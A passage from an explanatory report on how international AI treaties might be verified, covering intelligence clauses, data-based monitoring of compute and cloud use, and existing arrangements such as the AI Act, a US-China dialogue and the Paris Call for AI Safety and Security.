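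Several proposals encourage national spying in any case. The draft treaty requires members to use their own "national technical means" within international law, and defines the term to include cyber and signals intelligence. It also forbids members to interfere with one another's efforts or deliberately conceal things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such clauses only in treaties between two states, and think that a wider AI treaty would benefit from them. But a clause that covered hacking, and not just satellites that count missile silos, might let a government call an intrusion into a rival's AI company verification. It is also unclear whether encryption would count as forbidden concealment.

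Equal access to data would solve this less neatly for AI than it does for nuclear tests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that uses data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. These records reveal more than seismic data do. A competitor may infer from a sudden rise in a data centre's power use that a new model is on the way, and patterns of cloud use may reveal who the customers are. Members would have to blur the data before sharing them, which would hide some violations.

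### What exists so far

All the AI inspectorates and treaties described here are proposals. Krawec rates confidential hardware inventories as having low feasibility because no existing international body could require them, and Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose.

Existing arrangements are more modest. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to test AI safety in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. That arrangement is between a government and private organisations. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models and run its own evaluations of those models. But the Act applies to companies and exempts military uses, so it does not let one government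 check another's most sensitive work.

Rival states mostly have channels for talking. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. No public agreement yet gives either country the right to send inspectors into the other's data centres.
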